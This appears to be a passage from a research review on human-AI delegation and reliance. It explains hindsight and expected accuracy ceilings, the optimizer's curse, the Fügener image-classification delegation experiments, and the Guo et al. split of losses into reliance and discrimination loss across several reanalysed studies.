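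Choosing a model in hindsight can work much better than choosing from the information visible beforehand, even without luck. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, tested eight small language models on four sets of questions. Choosing the best model for each question in hindsight scored 9.7 to 30.7 points higher than using the best single model throughout. The strongest program that chose a model from the question alone recovered 7.5% to 14.4% of that gap. The models did not sample their answers at random, so a lucky draw cannot explain the rest. Either the questions did not reveal which model would be right, or the programs had not learned to use the clues. Shihab and colleagues warn that a program's failure does not prove the clues are missing.

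Each standard suits a different purpose. The hindsight standard describes what went wrong in a finished batch and identifies the items worth inspecting. The expected standard shows how much a better division of work could gain if someone knew every chance. The visible-information standard is the fair one for judging a delegator or deciding whether she needs training. Comparing the last two shows whether new information would be worth supplying. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) addresses that question by examining whether each party's decisions contain information the other has not used.

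### Estimating chances from answers

One answer to an item is not enough to estimate a party's chance of getting it wrong. The observed error rate is then either zero or one, and the expected formula gives the same split as hindsight. Chen had 30 recorded answers from each of 11 models to each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. With one answer per model, the estimated gap between the hindsight score and the best prior choice was zero by construction. It averaged 3.6 points with five answers and 4.4 with ten, and reached 5.1 with all 30. On two sets of mathematics problems, the full gaps were 3.5 and 0.4 points. These models sampled their answers with little randomness, so the figures may not apply to people.

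With only one recorded answer, the hindsight score depends on which answer happened to be kept. For one pair of models in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), the score ranged from 95.2% to 98.0%.

Researchers can estimate an AI's chance of being right on an item by running the model many times. People remember their earlier answers, so researchers usually ask several people about each item instead. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) reports the share of people who were right on cases that participants and an AI judged to be cancer or benign. The AI was wrong on one case that 86% of people got right, and right on another that only 6% of people got right. CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H, two public image collections, also include several human labels for each picture. *PLACO* (2026) uses these collections to simulate people, but it gives a simulated person the same chance of being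 right on every picture and uses the human labels only to choose that person's mistakes. That would not work for splitting errors, which requires knowing which pictures are harder for people.

A model can estimate chances that nobody has measured directly. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) estimate a person's chance of being right from her predicted answers to similar items, giving more weight to closer matches. They compare this chance with the AI's confidence, adjusted to match how often the AI is right. The method gives an estimate for each person rather than a group average, but errors in the model carry over into the split between delegation and execution errors. Their model correctly predicted 77.5% of participants' later decisions.

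Even with repeated answers, the formula overstates delegation error, because it picks whichever party has the higher observed success rate on each item, often because of luck. In the 0.7 example, with ten answers from each party to every item, the higher of the two observed rates averages 78%, though the true rate is 70%. A researcher would report eight points of delegation error that do not exist. With 100 answers from each party, the excess is still about 2.6 points. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, find that this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, inflates accuracy estimates by up to 8.7% with ten or fewer answers per model and question.

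One remedy is to choose the party using half of the answers and score the choice on the other half. Luck in the first half then cannot inflate the score, although the score tends to be slightly low because half the answers identify the better party less reliably than all of them would. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) applies this check to the related choice of how many answers a model should produce before taking a majority vote. Picking the best number for each problem and scoring it on the same answers gave a ceiling 14 points above a single answer for one model and 17 points for another. After correcting for the overstatement, the likely gains were 10 to 12 points and 11 to 14 points. Fowler and colleagues instead extrapolate to an unlimited number of answers, or fit a model of question difficulty and model ability.

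### Bounds on the best attainable score

Many studies have only one answer from each party to each item. Guo and colleagues show how to put upper and lower bounds on the best attainable score for such studies. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the item and both parties' answers, knows how often each party is right in such circumstances, and picks one of the two answers. Her score is easy to calculate if the same circumstances recur often. But when every item is a different text, each combination of item and answers appears only once, so the data can't be used to estimate directly how often each party is right in those circumstances.

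For the upper bound, they treat the frequencies in the collected data as the true probabilities. Since every combination appears only once, the imagined decision-maker in effect knows which answer was right. They call this hindsight score overfitted because it reflects luck in the data as well as real patterns.

For the lower bound, Guo and colleagues group similar combinations with k-means, a standard method for sorting data points into a chosen number of clusters. The decision-maker now sees only the cluster and picks whichever party does better in it on average. Hiding detail cannot raise her true expected score, so the result is a lower bound as long as the clusters are not so small that they overfit as well. To limit overfitting, they split the data at random, form the clusters on one part and test them on the other. More clusters usually raise the score on the first part but widen the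 gap between the two parts' scores, so they choose a number that balances these effects.

With all 100 photographs from the example in one group, the person and the AI would each get 75 right, so the lower bound is 75. If the researcher separates close-ups from distant shots, the person would get 45 of the close-ups right and the AI 40 of the distant shots, which raises the lower bound to 85. The upper bound, the hindsight score, is 94.5. The true best score in this invented case is 85, because the chances do not vary within either type of photograph. With real data, researchers would know only that the best score lies between the bounds. The grouping needs only one answer per item, because single answers can be used to estimate the average chance of being right in a large group.

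Guo and colleagues used the upper bound in their main reanalysis of three experiments, then repeated the analysis with the grouped version and reached the same conclusions. This agreement makes overfitting a less likely explanation for findings such as which type of loss is larger.

They measure uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the collected data and seeing how much the results vary when every figure is recalculated for each sample. In their illustration, 200 people each judge 20 defendants, giving 4,000 rows. Rows from the same person or about the same defendant are likely to resemble each other, so drawing single rows can make the results look too certain. Resampling by person and by defendant is safer. Bootstrapping does not correct the optimizer's curse, because the estimates overfit each new sample too.

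Estimates from small groups of items are especially uncertain. The hypothetical team in the previous section made five needless delegations in 100 items. Even if the items were independent, a 95% interval for the underlying rate would run from 1.6% to 11.3%. In some comparisons where people were right and the AI was wrong, Xu and colleagues had only five to 14 questions per dataset, which they say limits their conclusions.

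Choosing the better party from the same data adds further uncertainty. For one set of science questions, Shihab and colleagues calculate an ordinary 95% interval of 6.6 to 13.6 points for the gap between the best single model and the hindsight score. The interval widens to 1.6 to 18.1 points when they account for having picked the best of eight models on those same questions. The correction should be smaller when choosing between only a person and an AI, but it still matters when their accuracies are close.

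### Reporting hindsight figures as a ceiling

Hindsight figures are still worth reporting because they need only one answer from each party and let readers compare a study with earlier work. Raees and Papangelis find that much of that work defines over- and under-reliance by whether the advice was correct. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) likewise counts "opportunity" items, where a person could correct the AI, and "risk" items, where the person could replace the AI's right answer with a wrong one.

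They also set a ceiling that no delegator can exceed on the same items, because the best score in hindsight is at least as high as the best under the expected standard, which is at least as high as the best with visible information. A low ceiling is therefore informative by itself, but a high one shows only that the two parties often succeed on different items, which may be due to luck.

A hindsight figure should therefore come with the number of items in each of the four groups, each party's accuracy alone, and an interval that reflects the number of people and items. The report should also state how many answers each party gave and how the researchers arrived at the human answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, for example, uses the most common answer among several raters, so an item that three out of five people get right counts as one that "the human" gets right, even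 though a rater picked at random from the five would have only a 60% chance of being right. Most importantly, the report should include a lower bound or an estimate under one of the other standards. The photograph team, for example, can expect 79 right answers, compared with 75 for either party alone, 85 for the best choice by type of photograph, and 94.5 in hindsight. Someone who saw only the 79 and the 94.5 would expect better delegation to gain 15.5 points, when it could gain six.

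## What the image-classification experiments show

The poodle experiment and its follow-ups provide unusually complete figures for splitting a delegating team's errors. Fügener, Grahl, Gupta and Ketter described the experiments in working papers from 2019 to 2021 and in a 2022 journal article. Their AI was Inception v3, an image-recognition network from 2016, so the results are historical. They show how people worked with an AI that was slightly better than the average participant and worse than the best. At least one participant labelled all 100 pictures correctly.

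### People delegating and the AI delegating

In August 2018, Fügener and colleagues randomly assigned 449 Mechanical Turk workers to three groups. The 149 workers in the first group labelled the 100 pictures alone. The 154 in the second could delegate to the AI and knew its accuracy from the start. The 146 in the third supplied the answers for the simulated inversion.

In the table below, the percentages of correct answers are published results. The other columns, in percentage points, come from applying the basic calculation to those results.

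| | Correct | All errors | Shared failures | Delegation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% | 28.3 | 10.1 | 18.2 |
| AI alone | 77.0% | 23.0 | 10.1 | 12.9 |
| People delegating to the AI | 74.0% | 26.0 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| AI delegating to people | 87.0% | 13.0 | 10.1 | 2.9 |
| Best allocation in hindsight | 89.9% | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0 |

When people delegated, about 61% of the team's errors were delegation errors, compared with about 22% under inversion. Being able to delegate raised people's accuracy by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant, and they were still less accurate than the AI.

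Most of the 15.9 points seem to come from missed delegations. Fügener and colleagues (2019) report that people correctly labelled 74.9% of the pictures they kept. When they repeated this condition with new participants, people delegated 13.1% of the pictures. If the rate was similar the first time, about 22 of the 26 points of error arose on pictures that people kept, and only about four on pictures they gave to the AI. Needless delegations can then explain at most about four of the 15.9 points, which leaves about 12 or more for missed delegations.

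For inversion, the researchers set the AI's threshold at 0.717, the average accuracy of the people who worked alone. The AI correctly labelled 98.6% of the pictures it kept. Since it gave one answer to each of 100 pictures, it must have kept 69 to 74, with one mistake among them, and handed over the other 26 to 31. Those included 22 of its 23 mistakes and four to nine pictures that it would have labelled correctly.

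By the same arithmetic, people were right on 54% to 61% of the pictures they received, while the AI would have been right on 15% to 29%. That difference accounts for the ten points that inversion gained over the AI alone. Of the 2.9 points of delegation error that remained, at most one point came from pictures the AI kept and got wrong, and the rest came from pictures it handed to people unnecessarily.

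Inversion also worked with weak partners. Only three of the 146 human-AI pairs scored below the AI alone. The exact threshold mattered little, since any value from 0.65 to 0.81 gave an accuracy above 84%.

### How far to trust the split

The figure of 10.1 points for shared failures comes from people who labelled every picture without help. Applying it to the 154 people who could delegate assumes that they knew as much and tried as hard as those who couldn't. Random assignment makes this reasonable for the group average, but not for classifying individual mistakes. Judging by how much participants varied, sampling error could also move the 74.0% by about 1.6 points in either direction, and the 15.9 points of delegation error would change by the same amount.

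The two working papers are also inconsistent about which group produced the 89.9%. The 2019 paper and the later paper's discussion section attribute it to the inversion group, but the later paper's results section attributes it to "Treatment 1", which elsewhere in that paper means the people who worked alone. If the figure came from the inversion group, the 2.9 points compare the same people's answers under two allocations, and only rounding can make them wrong. Otherwise, both delegation figures use a ceiling from another group. The two groups were random samples from the same pool and did the same task, so their ceilings should be close.

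A bigger concern is that the inversion group labelled all 100 pictures, including the easy ones. In a working system, people would see only the 26 to 31 pictures that the AI found difficult, which might hold their attention better or tire them. An experiment by Hemmer and others, described in the review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), is somewhat reassuring. When an AI handed tasks to people, their performance and satisfaction improved whether or not they knew that the AI was delegating.

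The ceiling is calculated in hindsight, so some of the 15.9 points could reflect luck. Under inversion, however, the AI chose which pictures to delegate using only its scores and a threshold, before anyone checked an answer, and still reached 87.0%. A delegator with the AI's information could therefore have avoided about 13 of the 15.9 points, and luck can explain at most the other 2.9.

The people who delegated, however, had to decide without the AI's scores, using the picture, the AI's overall accuracy and their own sense of whether they knew the answer. By the visible-information standard, their delegation error depends on how accurate that sense was, which the first study did not measure.

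### Teaching people a rule

The second study, with 453 new participants, tested three explanations for the poor delegation. People might not know which pictures they could label, might not have thought of a good rule for delegating, or might not want to use the AI. All participants rated their certainty about each picture from 1 to 4. One group delegated freely, as before. Fügener and colleagues advised a second group to delegate every picture rated below 4. For a third group, the computer delegated those pictures automatically.

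| | Pictures delegated | Correct | Delegation errors (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% | 15.1 points |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% | 13.2 points |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% | 12.4 points |

The last column subtracts each accuracy from the first study's 89.9%, on the assumption that the new participants had similar abilities.

Explaining the rule led people to hand the AI 21 more pictures in every hundred, but their accuracy rose by only 1.9 points. Handing over 21 pictures at random would have raised it by about 1.1 points, because the AI's average accuracy was 5.3 points higher than that of people working alone. The improvement from explaining the rule was not statistically significant, and the 2.7-point improvement from enforcing it barely was. Neither group's accuracy differed significantly from the AI's, which they could have matched by giving it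 every picture.

The rule was sensible on average. In the free-choice group, people were right on 43% of the kept pictures that they rated 1 (most uncertain), 52% of those rated 2, 68% of those rated 3 and 87% of those rated 4 (certain). The AI's accuracy of 77% falls between the figures for ratings 3 and 4, which is where the rule set its cutoff. People also had some metaknowledge, since they were twice as accurate when certain as when most uncertain.

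People were much less aware of which pictures they could label when the pictures were difficult. The researchers measured difficulty by the share of people in the first study who had recognised each picture without help. Fewer than 70% had recognised each of the 41 difficult pictures. Among these, the delegation rate barely changed with difficulty. The researchers' fitted line for the first study implies a delegation rate of about 17% for a picture that 10% of people could recognise, and about 19% for one that 60% could recognise. If all participants had known exactly which pictures they could label, about 90% would have delegated the first picture and 40% the second.

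For the other 59 pictures, the fitted delegation rate falls from 18% for a picture that 70% of people recognised to 2% for one that everyone recognised.

Certainty ratings in the second study followed the same pattern. In the free-choice group, the fitted average rating was 2.7 for a picture that 10% of people recognised and 2.9 for one that 60% recognised. Across the easier pictures, it rose from 2.8 to 3.9. People acted consistently on these ratings, delegating more of the pictures that seemed hard to them, but they misjudged which pictures were hard.

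Fügener and colleagues describe delegation of the difficult pictures as random, even after they had explained the rule. That claim is stronger than 41 pictures can support. With the rule explained, the fitted delegation rate was about 63% for a picture that one person in ten recognised and 51% for one that six in ten recognised. The slope was in the right direction but too uncertain to distinguish from a flat line. The 2019 paper, which placed 40 pictures in the difficult group, estimated a steeper slope that came close to the usual threshold for significance. A safer conclusion is that people's delegation was only weakly related to difficulty on these pictures.

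### Feedback and blurred pictures

If people misjudge what they know, telling them when they are wrong might help. The 2019 paper, but not the later one, includes an experiment on this with 604 people. Fügener and colleagues divided the pictures into two comparable sets of 50. During the first set, some participants learned after each picture whether they had been right and what the correct answer was. During the second, some could delegate to the AI.

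Feedback made almost no difference. On the second set, people who could delegate were right on 76% of the pictures without earlier feedback and 77% with it. They delegated 19% of the pictures without feedback and 20% with it. People who could not delegate were right on 71% either way.

Human delegation looks better in the same experiment than in the first study. Being able to delegate raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 points. According to the published abstract of 2022, people "did not benefit from delegation to the AI", which fits the first study but not this one. In both studies, though, people who delegated failed to beat the AI.

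In February 2021, the researchers tested fuller feedback with 289 people. After every picture, one group saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one. This group scored 54.4% and delegated 12.4% of the pictures, compared with 53.4% and 12.0% for the group without feedback. Participants varied so widely that the data are compatible with anything from a loss of four points to a gain of six. The earlier experiment gave a more precise range, from a loss of about one point to a gain of about three. An hour of feedback therefore seems to improve delegation little. Neither experiment tested longer training.

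The researchers also checked whether inversion depended on the pictures resembling the AI's training data. In January 2021, they lowered the resolution of all 100 pictures and recruited 299 people. The AI's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%. People working alone were right on 48.1% of the pictures. People who could delegate did so for only 7.6% of the pictures and were right on 51.2%.

The AI's scores still picked out many of its mistakes. Simulated inversion beat both the AI and the people at every threshold below 0.95. At the best threshold, 0.50, it was about 63% accurate, nine points higher than the AI alone. The researchers picked that threshold after seeing the results, so the figure may be slightly too high. But 0.50 was close to people's average accuracy, which the original rule would have used as the threshold.

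Fügener and colleagues don't report how accurate the best allocation in hindsight would have been for the blurred pictures, so the errors can't be fully split. That accuracy must be at least 63%, however, so shared failures account for at most 37 percentage points of error. People who delegated had an error rate of about 49%, so at least 12 points of it must have come from delegation errors.

### Was metaknowledge the problem?

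In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), the journal version of the work, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues conclude that people delegated badly because they lacked metaknowledge, not because they were averse to algorithms. They call this lack an unconscious trait, unlike a reluctance to use AI. In their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they also distinguish it from bounded rationality, in which people settle for a decision that is good enough. People who settle may still know how hard the task is, but the participants often didn't know this.

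The second study provides good evidence that people were not determined to avoid the AI. When people learned a rule, they delegated more than twice as often, and about as often as the computer did for the group without a choice. They also tended to delegate the pictures they were less certain about. People determined to avoid the AI would have ignored the rule or kept pictures they were unsure about.

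But the evidence doesn't rule out a milder reluctance to delegate. Participants who followed the rule may have done so only because the experimenters advised it. Without that advice, half of the second study's free-choice group delegated at most 8% of the pictures, and a quarter delegated at most 1%. The higher certainty ratings under the enforced rule could be another sign of reluctance.

The February 2021 experiment is even harder to explain by metaknowledge about individual pictures. Participants without feedback classified barely half of the pictures correctly, and would have scored 77% by delegating every picture to the AI. Yet half of them delegated one picture in a hundred or fewer. They may have overrated themselves, disliked using the AI, or done the task carelessly, as the reports of poorer work during the pandemic suggest.

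*Knowing (Not) to Know* distinguishes two kinds of metaknowledge, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches her overall success rate. Resolution is how well her confidence separates the items she gets right from those she gets wrong. A participant who expects to label 72 of 100 pictures correctly, and does, is perfectly calibrated. But if she can't tell which 28 she got wrong, she has no resolution, and her choice of pictures to delegate will be no better than chance.

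In the first experiment, participants could earn a dollar by guessing their score to within five pictures, and on average they overestimated it by 8%. These guesses measure only calibration. Poor calibration can lead people to delegate too rarely overall, as many of the 2021 participants did. Poor resolution better explains the second study, where people delegated far more pictures but gained little.

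Even with perfect resolution, the rule might have produced poor results, because the AI may also have struggled with the pictures that people were unsure about. The AI's scores were very useful for choosing which pictures to hand over, but they were not precise. It handed over between four and nine pictures that it had labelled correctly, although the blog summary claims that it "knows precisely what it does not know".

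### Later delegation studies

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the poodle experiment with a current image model. The closest later evidence comes from other tasks in which people decide case by case whether to delegate.

In their estate-agent experiment, von Zahn and colleagues gave each of the 149 participants four flats to price. Before starting, some of the agents saw plots showing how features such as living space affected the AI's predictions. All the agents knew in advance that they would later have to price every flat, including those they delegated, so delegating saved them no work. Their prices for the delegated flats are the kind of human answers missing from the poodle experiment.

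The agents were badly overconfident. Those who had not seen the plots expected 54% of their estimates to be within 10% of the listing price, but only 11% were. The plots lowered agents' confidence to 44% and increased the share of flats they delegated from 41% to 54%, with no statistically significant change in their accuracy.

Prediction errors were far lower among agents who had seen the plots. For flats whose details the agents could see before deciding, the average error was:

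| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Agents without the plots | €335,426 |
| Agents with the plots | €183,929 |
| AI alone | €113,524 |
| Best allocation | €92,450 |

The execution loss is the error under the best allocation. The agents who saw the plots therefore had almost equal execution and delegation losses, at €92,450 and €91,479. If the same best allocation applied to the agents without plots, their delegation loss was about €243,000, or 72% of their total loss. These splits are calculated from the published averages, which a few wildly wrong prices can strongly affect.

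The plots seem to have removed more than half of the delegation loss, while the explained rule in the poodle experiments removed less than two of about 15 points. This may be because the plots gave people a reason to doubt themselves, whereas the rule covered what to do when in doubt. The tasks, participants and measures differ too much to confirm this.

A second experiment, in April 2025, tested resolution directly. Von Zahn and colleagues asked 200 finance and insurance workers to predict whether borrowers had repaid loans. An earlier group had been right 80.5% of the time on the easier loans and 46.2% on the harder ones. Without an explanation of the AI's logic, participants' average confidence in their own predictions was 69.8% for the easier loans and 67.5% for the harder ones, a gap of about two points compared with the earlier group's 34-point gap in accuracy.

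This is much like the flat certainty ratings for difficult pictures, though the task was different and the participants worked in the field. Explanations lowered confidence to 66.2% on the easier loans and 61.0% on the harder ones. Participants then delegated 59.1% of the loans instead of 53.5%, and the share of correct predictions rose from 63.2% to 66.0%. Resolution improved, but confidence was still far from tracking accuracy.

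Differences between individuals are consistent with this explanation. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports that Taudien, Walzner and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself*, found that people who are better at monitoring their own thinking are more likely to delegate to an AI appropriately. Fügener, Gupta and Ketter also co-wrote *Know Thyself*, so it extends their explanation but does not test it independently.

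Delegation depends on more than metaknowledge. In experiments with grammar, travel and visual questions, Biswas and colleagues found that people were much more likely to delegate when they believed the AI would be accurate. The link was weakest for the visual questions, where people already delegated often. Biswas and colleagues define delegation differently from Fügener and colleagues, but their finding suggests that people also consider what they think of the AI, which the rule that Fügener and colleagues taught left out.

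### What a stronger AI would change

A stronger AI turns some execution errors into delegation errors, even if people behave as before. If a person mislabels a picture instead of delegating it to an AI that would also have got it wrong, that is an execution error, but the same mistake becomes a delegation error once the AI can label the picture correctly.

If the participants in the first study had worked with a perfect AI but kept the same pictures, they would still have mislabelled about 22 of them. The team would have scored 78%, only four points more than with Inception v3, and all of its errors would have been delegation errors. People who knew the AI was perfect would probably delegate more, but the 2021 participants show that a large advantage for the AI doesn't guarantee this.

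The flat-price experiment comes closer to this situation. The AI's average error was only about €21,000 above that of the best allocation, so agents would have avoided most of their delegation loss by giving it every flat.

Inversion has less to offer as the AI improves, unless people can still correct a good share of its remaining mistakes. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), teams labelled photographs distorted by heavy noise, and a statistical model combined the members' answers according to their confidence. Teams that included a person consistently beat teams made up only of machines, which suggests that people can still contribute alongside several machines, at least on such pictures. Combining answers in this way resembles the augmentation that *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* considers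 alongside automation. The teams didn't delegate, so the result doesn't show that a delegator could have identified which pictures to give to people.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* cites the 2022 article to support the idea that AI-to-human delegation makes it easier to work with "super-human systems". Inception v3 was superhuman only in a weak sense, since it beat the average participant by about five points. Inversion worked because people could recognise more than half of the 23 pictures the AI got wrong. If they could have recognised only two, even a perfect delegator would have raised the team's score from 77% to 79%.

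## Decision tasks with AI advice: how often people follow it, and on which items

In most research on AI-assisted decisions, unlike in the delegation experiments, people see the AI's answer before they accept or overrule it. Guo and colleagues separately measure the losses from following the AI too often or too rarely and from following it on the wrong items. They reanalysed three earlier experiments and found that the problem the original researchers had suspected was not always the one that caused the larger loss.

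### Two kinds of loss

The method starts with two scores, a baseline and a benchmark. The baseline is the score from always using the same source, either the person's own answers or the AI's, whichever does better. The benchmark is the expected score of the ideal decision-maker described earlier, who always picks the answer more likely to be right. The difference between the two scores is the most that choosing between the answers can add to the baseline.

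The reliance level records how often the person follows the AI when the two of them differ:

reliance level = disagreements on which she ends with the AI's answer ÷ all disagreements

The ideal decision-maker then repeats the task under a restriction. She must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but she may choose the items. She ranks the disagreements by how much likelier the AI is to be right than the person, and follows the AI from the top of the list until she has used up her quota. Her score separates the two losses:

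reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's reliance level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at the person's reliance level − the person's actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Suppose the person in the 100-item example now sees the AI's answers, and that she and the AI give the same wrong answer on the ten items they both fail. They disagree on 35 items, of which the AI gets 20 right and she gets 15 right. She follows the AI on 14 of the 35, so her reliance level is 40%. Under the best allocation, she would follow it on the 20 it gets right, or 57%.

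If the 14 items on which she followed the AI had all been ones that only the AI got right, she would have scored 84: the 55 that both get right, those 14, and the 15 that only she gets right. That is 6 points below the benchmark of 90, which she lost by following the AI too rarely. She scored 74, so she lost another 10 points by following it on the wrong items. Dividing each loss by the 15-point gap between baseline and benchmark gives a reliance loss of 0.40 and a discrimination loss of 0.67. They add up to more than 1 because she scored below the baseline of 75.

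The same numbers follow from her 11 missed and five needless delegations. Pair each needless delegation with a missed one. If she swapped her choices on the two items, she would correct both errors and still follow the AI equally often, so the five pairs account for the 10 points of discrimination loss. She could correct the remaining six missed delegations only by following the AI more often, so they account for the 6 points of reliance loss. In general, when exactly one party is right on each disagreement, the reliance loss in points is the difference between the two counts, and the discrimination loss is twice the smaller count.

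### What the two losses depend on

A person can have a large discrimination loss without being unusually bad at choosing. The table compares her with people who face the same 35 disagreements and don't try to tell good advice from bad. All losses are in points.

| | Follows the AI | Score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own choices | 14 | 74 | 6 | 10 |
| Follows at random | 14 | 72 | 6 | 12 |
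| Follows at random | 20 | 72.9 | 0 | 17.1 |
| Always follows | 35 | 75 | 15 | 0 |
| Never follows | 0 | 70 | 20 | 0 |

Someone who always follows the AI has no discrimination loss, because following it on every item leaves no choice of items. Tossing a coin more often can raise the discrimination loss from 12 points to 17 without any change in skill. The fairest comparison is therefore with following the AI at the same rate on randomly chosen items, and the person in this example does only two points better than that.

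The result also depends on which rate the ideal decision-maker has to match. In the original example, the person could have scored the full 90 while still handing over 30 of the 100 items. If the ideal decision-maker has to match that overall rate, there is no reliance loss, and the whole 16-point loss comes from choosing the wrong items to hand over. A manager looking at the overall rate would conclude that she delegates often enough, but one looking at disagreements would want her to follow the AI more. For advice, the rate on disagreements is more useful, because accepting an answer she already holds doesn't change her decision. A delegator who can't see the AI's answer doesn't know which items are disagreements, so the overall rate describes her choice better.

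On questions with more than two possible answers, a person and the AI can both be wrong and still disagree. If she and the AI had given different wrong answers on all ten items they both missed, she would have followed the AI on 18 of 45 disagreements. The best possible score at that rate is 88, which makes the reliance loss 2 points and the discrimination loss 14. Her final answers are still right and wrong on the same items as before.

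Pooling participants' data can also hide misreliance. Suppose one person misses eight chances to follow the AI and another follows it eight times when they shouldn't. Together they follow it the right number of times, so their 16 points of loss appear to be discrimination loss. When each person is analyzed separately, all 16 points are reliance loss, and the two people need opposite advice. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each participant with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI at that participant's own rate.

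### When the AI is far better

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine ones from TripAdvisor or deceptive ones made up by other Turk workers. The AI was a simple classifier that gave each word a weight, and it judged 87% of the 320 test reviews correctly. Each condition had 80 workers, who each judged 20 reviews. Some worked alone, while others saw highlighted words, similar reviews, the AI's verdict, or the verdict together with an explanation or a statement of the AI's accuracy.

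People working alone did little better than a coin toss, at 51.1%. Seeing the AI's verdict improved their accuracy by about 21% in relative terms, to roughly 62%. Those who also learned how accurate the AI was reached 74.6%, according to the survey of earlier results by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*

The advised workers were wrong on 25.4% of reviews and the AI on 13%, so at least 12.4 percentage points of the workers' error came from reviews that the AI had judged correctly. Because there were only two possible verdicts, the workers must have given the opposite verdict from the AI on those reviews.

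Guo and colleagues found that the AI alone beat the advised participants in every condition. Even the ideal decision-maker barely improved on the AI, because the human answers added almost no information to it. They conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether a team can beat its better member. This is fair, although Lai and Tan had set out to raise human accuracy while leaving people in charge. The formulas also divide losses by the possible gain, so when that gain is this small, losses are easier to interpret in percentage points. If the benchmark were 89%, a score of 74.6% would be 14.4 points below it, but the formulas would give a total loss of 7.2 times the possible gain.

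In the reanalysis, participants who were told the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as those who saw words shaded by importance, but a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognize where the AI would do better than they would. But the figure was the same for every review, so it could not have shown them which ones the AI had misjudged. Lai and Tan found that people followed the AI more after seeing an accuracy statement, even when the stated accuracy was low. Perhaps some participants began to accept every verdict, which by definition leaves no discrimination loss.

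### When the two are evenly matched

Bansal and colleagues wanted an experiment in which a team could beat both of its members, so they chose items on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. One of their tasks used 20 questions from a preparation book for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), each with four possible answers. The AI, a language model trained on similar questions, got 65% right, and people in a pilot study got 67%. About 100 people per condition answered the questions alone, with the AI's answer and confidence, or with both of these and one of three kinds of explanation.

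In every team condition, people working with the AI were more accurate than either the AI or people working alone. People shown the AI's answer and confidence were 20.1% more accurate, in relative terms, than people working alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further. On the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues attributed the lack of improvement to over-reliance.

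Guo and colleagues agree that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but they found that this reduced performance very little. The teams achieved only a small part of the possible improvement from baseline to benchmark, and discrimination loss accounted for nearly all of the rest.

Over-reliance can be real but account for few of a team's errors. Suppose a person and an AI each get 65 of 100 questions right. Both are right on 40, each alone is right on 25, and they give the same wrong answer on the other ten. The person follows the AI on 27 of the 50 disagreements, two more than the 25 where it is right, but on ten of those 27 she was right and it was wrong. She scores 72, which is better than either alone but 18 short of the benchmark of 90. Correcting how often she follows the AI would gain her at most two of those points, and the other 16 depend on which questions she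 follows it on.

Now suppose an explanation leads her to follow the AI on four more questions where it is right and four more where it is wrong. Her score stays at 72, but 10 of the 18 points are now reliance loss. Bansal and colleagues suspected this kind of effect. But the reanalysis found no significant change in either loss when people saw explanations, so any such effect was probably small. It also suggests that explanations should show people where the AI tends to be right, rather than make them trust it more or less overall.

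The reanalysis tends to overstate how often people follow the AI. Participants saw the AI's answer along with the question, so nobody recorded what they would have said without it. Guo and colleagues fill in this missing answer with a draw from the answers people gave to the same question. Suppose half of all people would give the AI's answer to a question anyway, and a participant ignores the AI completely. When the answer drawn for her differs from the AI's, she will still appear to have followed the AI half the time. Some of the apparent over-reliance in the LSAT data may come from this.

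The other reason is luck, because the main analysis uses a hindsight score as its benchmark. Discrimination loss was still the main loss on the LSAT questions in the grouped version, so the conclusion looks sound, even if the size of the loss is uncertain.

### Predicting re-arrest

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether offenders from Pennsylvania would be re-arrested within three years. The profiles came from a set of 3,523 offenders, 42% of whom had been re-arrested in that time. Participants gave a percentage risk and a yes-or-no prediction. One group saw the algorithm's risk estimate at once, and the other saw it only after answering.

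The researchers expected anchoring, meaning that people who saw the algorithm's estimate before answering would stay closer to it. They found no sign of this, and people who answered first ended up closer to the estimates. Participants did worse than the algorithm on every measure. They also often predicted a re-arrest after putting the risk well below 50%, so their yes-or-no predictions can't be inferred from their percentages.

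People reported revising their risk estimates almost twice as often as their yes-or-no predictions. Consistent with this, the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues found that advised participants beat unaided people on the risk estimates but only equalled them on the yes-or-no predictions. The algorithm gave participants a percentage but no yes-or-no prediction, which may explain why they revised their risk estimates more often.

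Guo and colleagues also conclude, partly from their higher scores, that people are better at the percentage task. The scoring rule produces some of that difference. It takes one minus the squared error, so someone who knew nothing about individual offenders would score about 0.76 by answering 42% for everyone, but 0.58 by always answering "no". The comparison with unaided people is better evidence, because both groups faced the same rule. The method also assumes that a person picks either her own estimate or the algorithm's, but a revised percentage can fall between the two.

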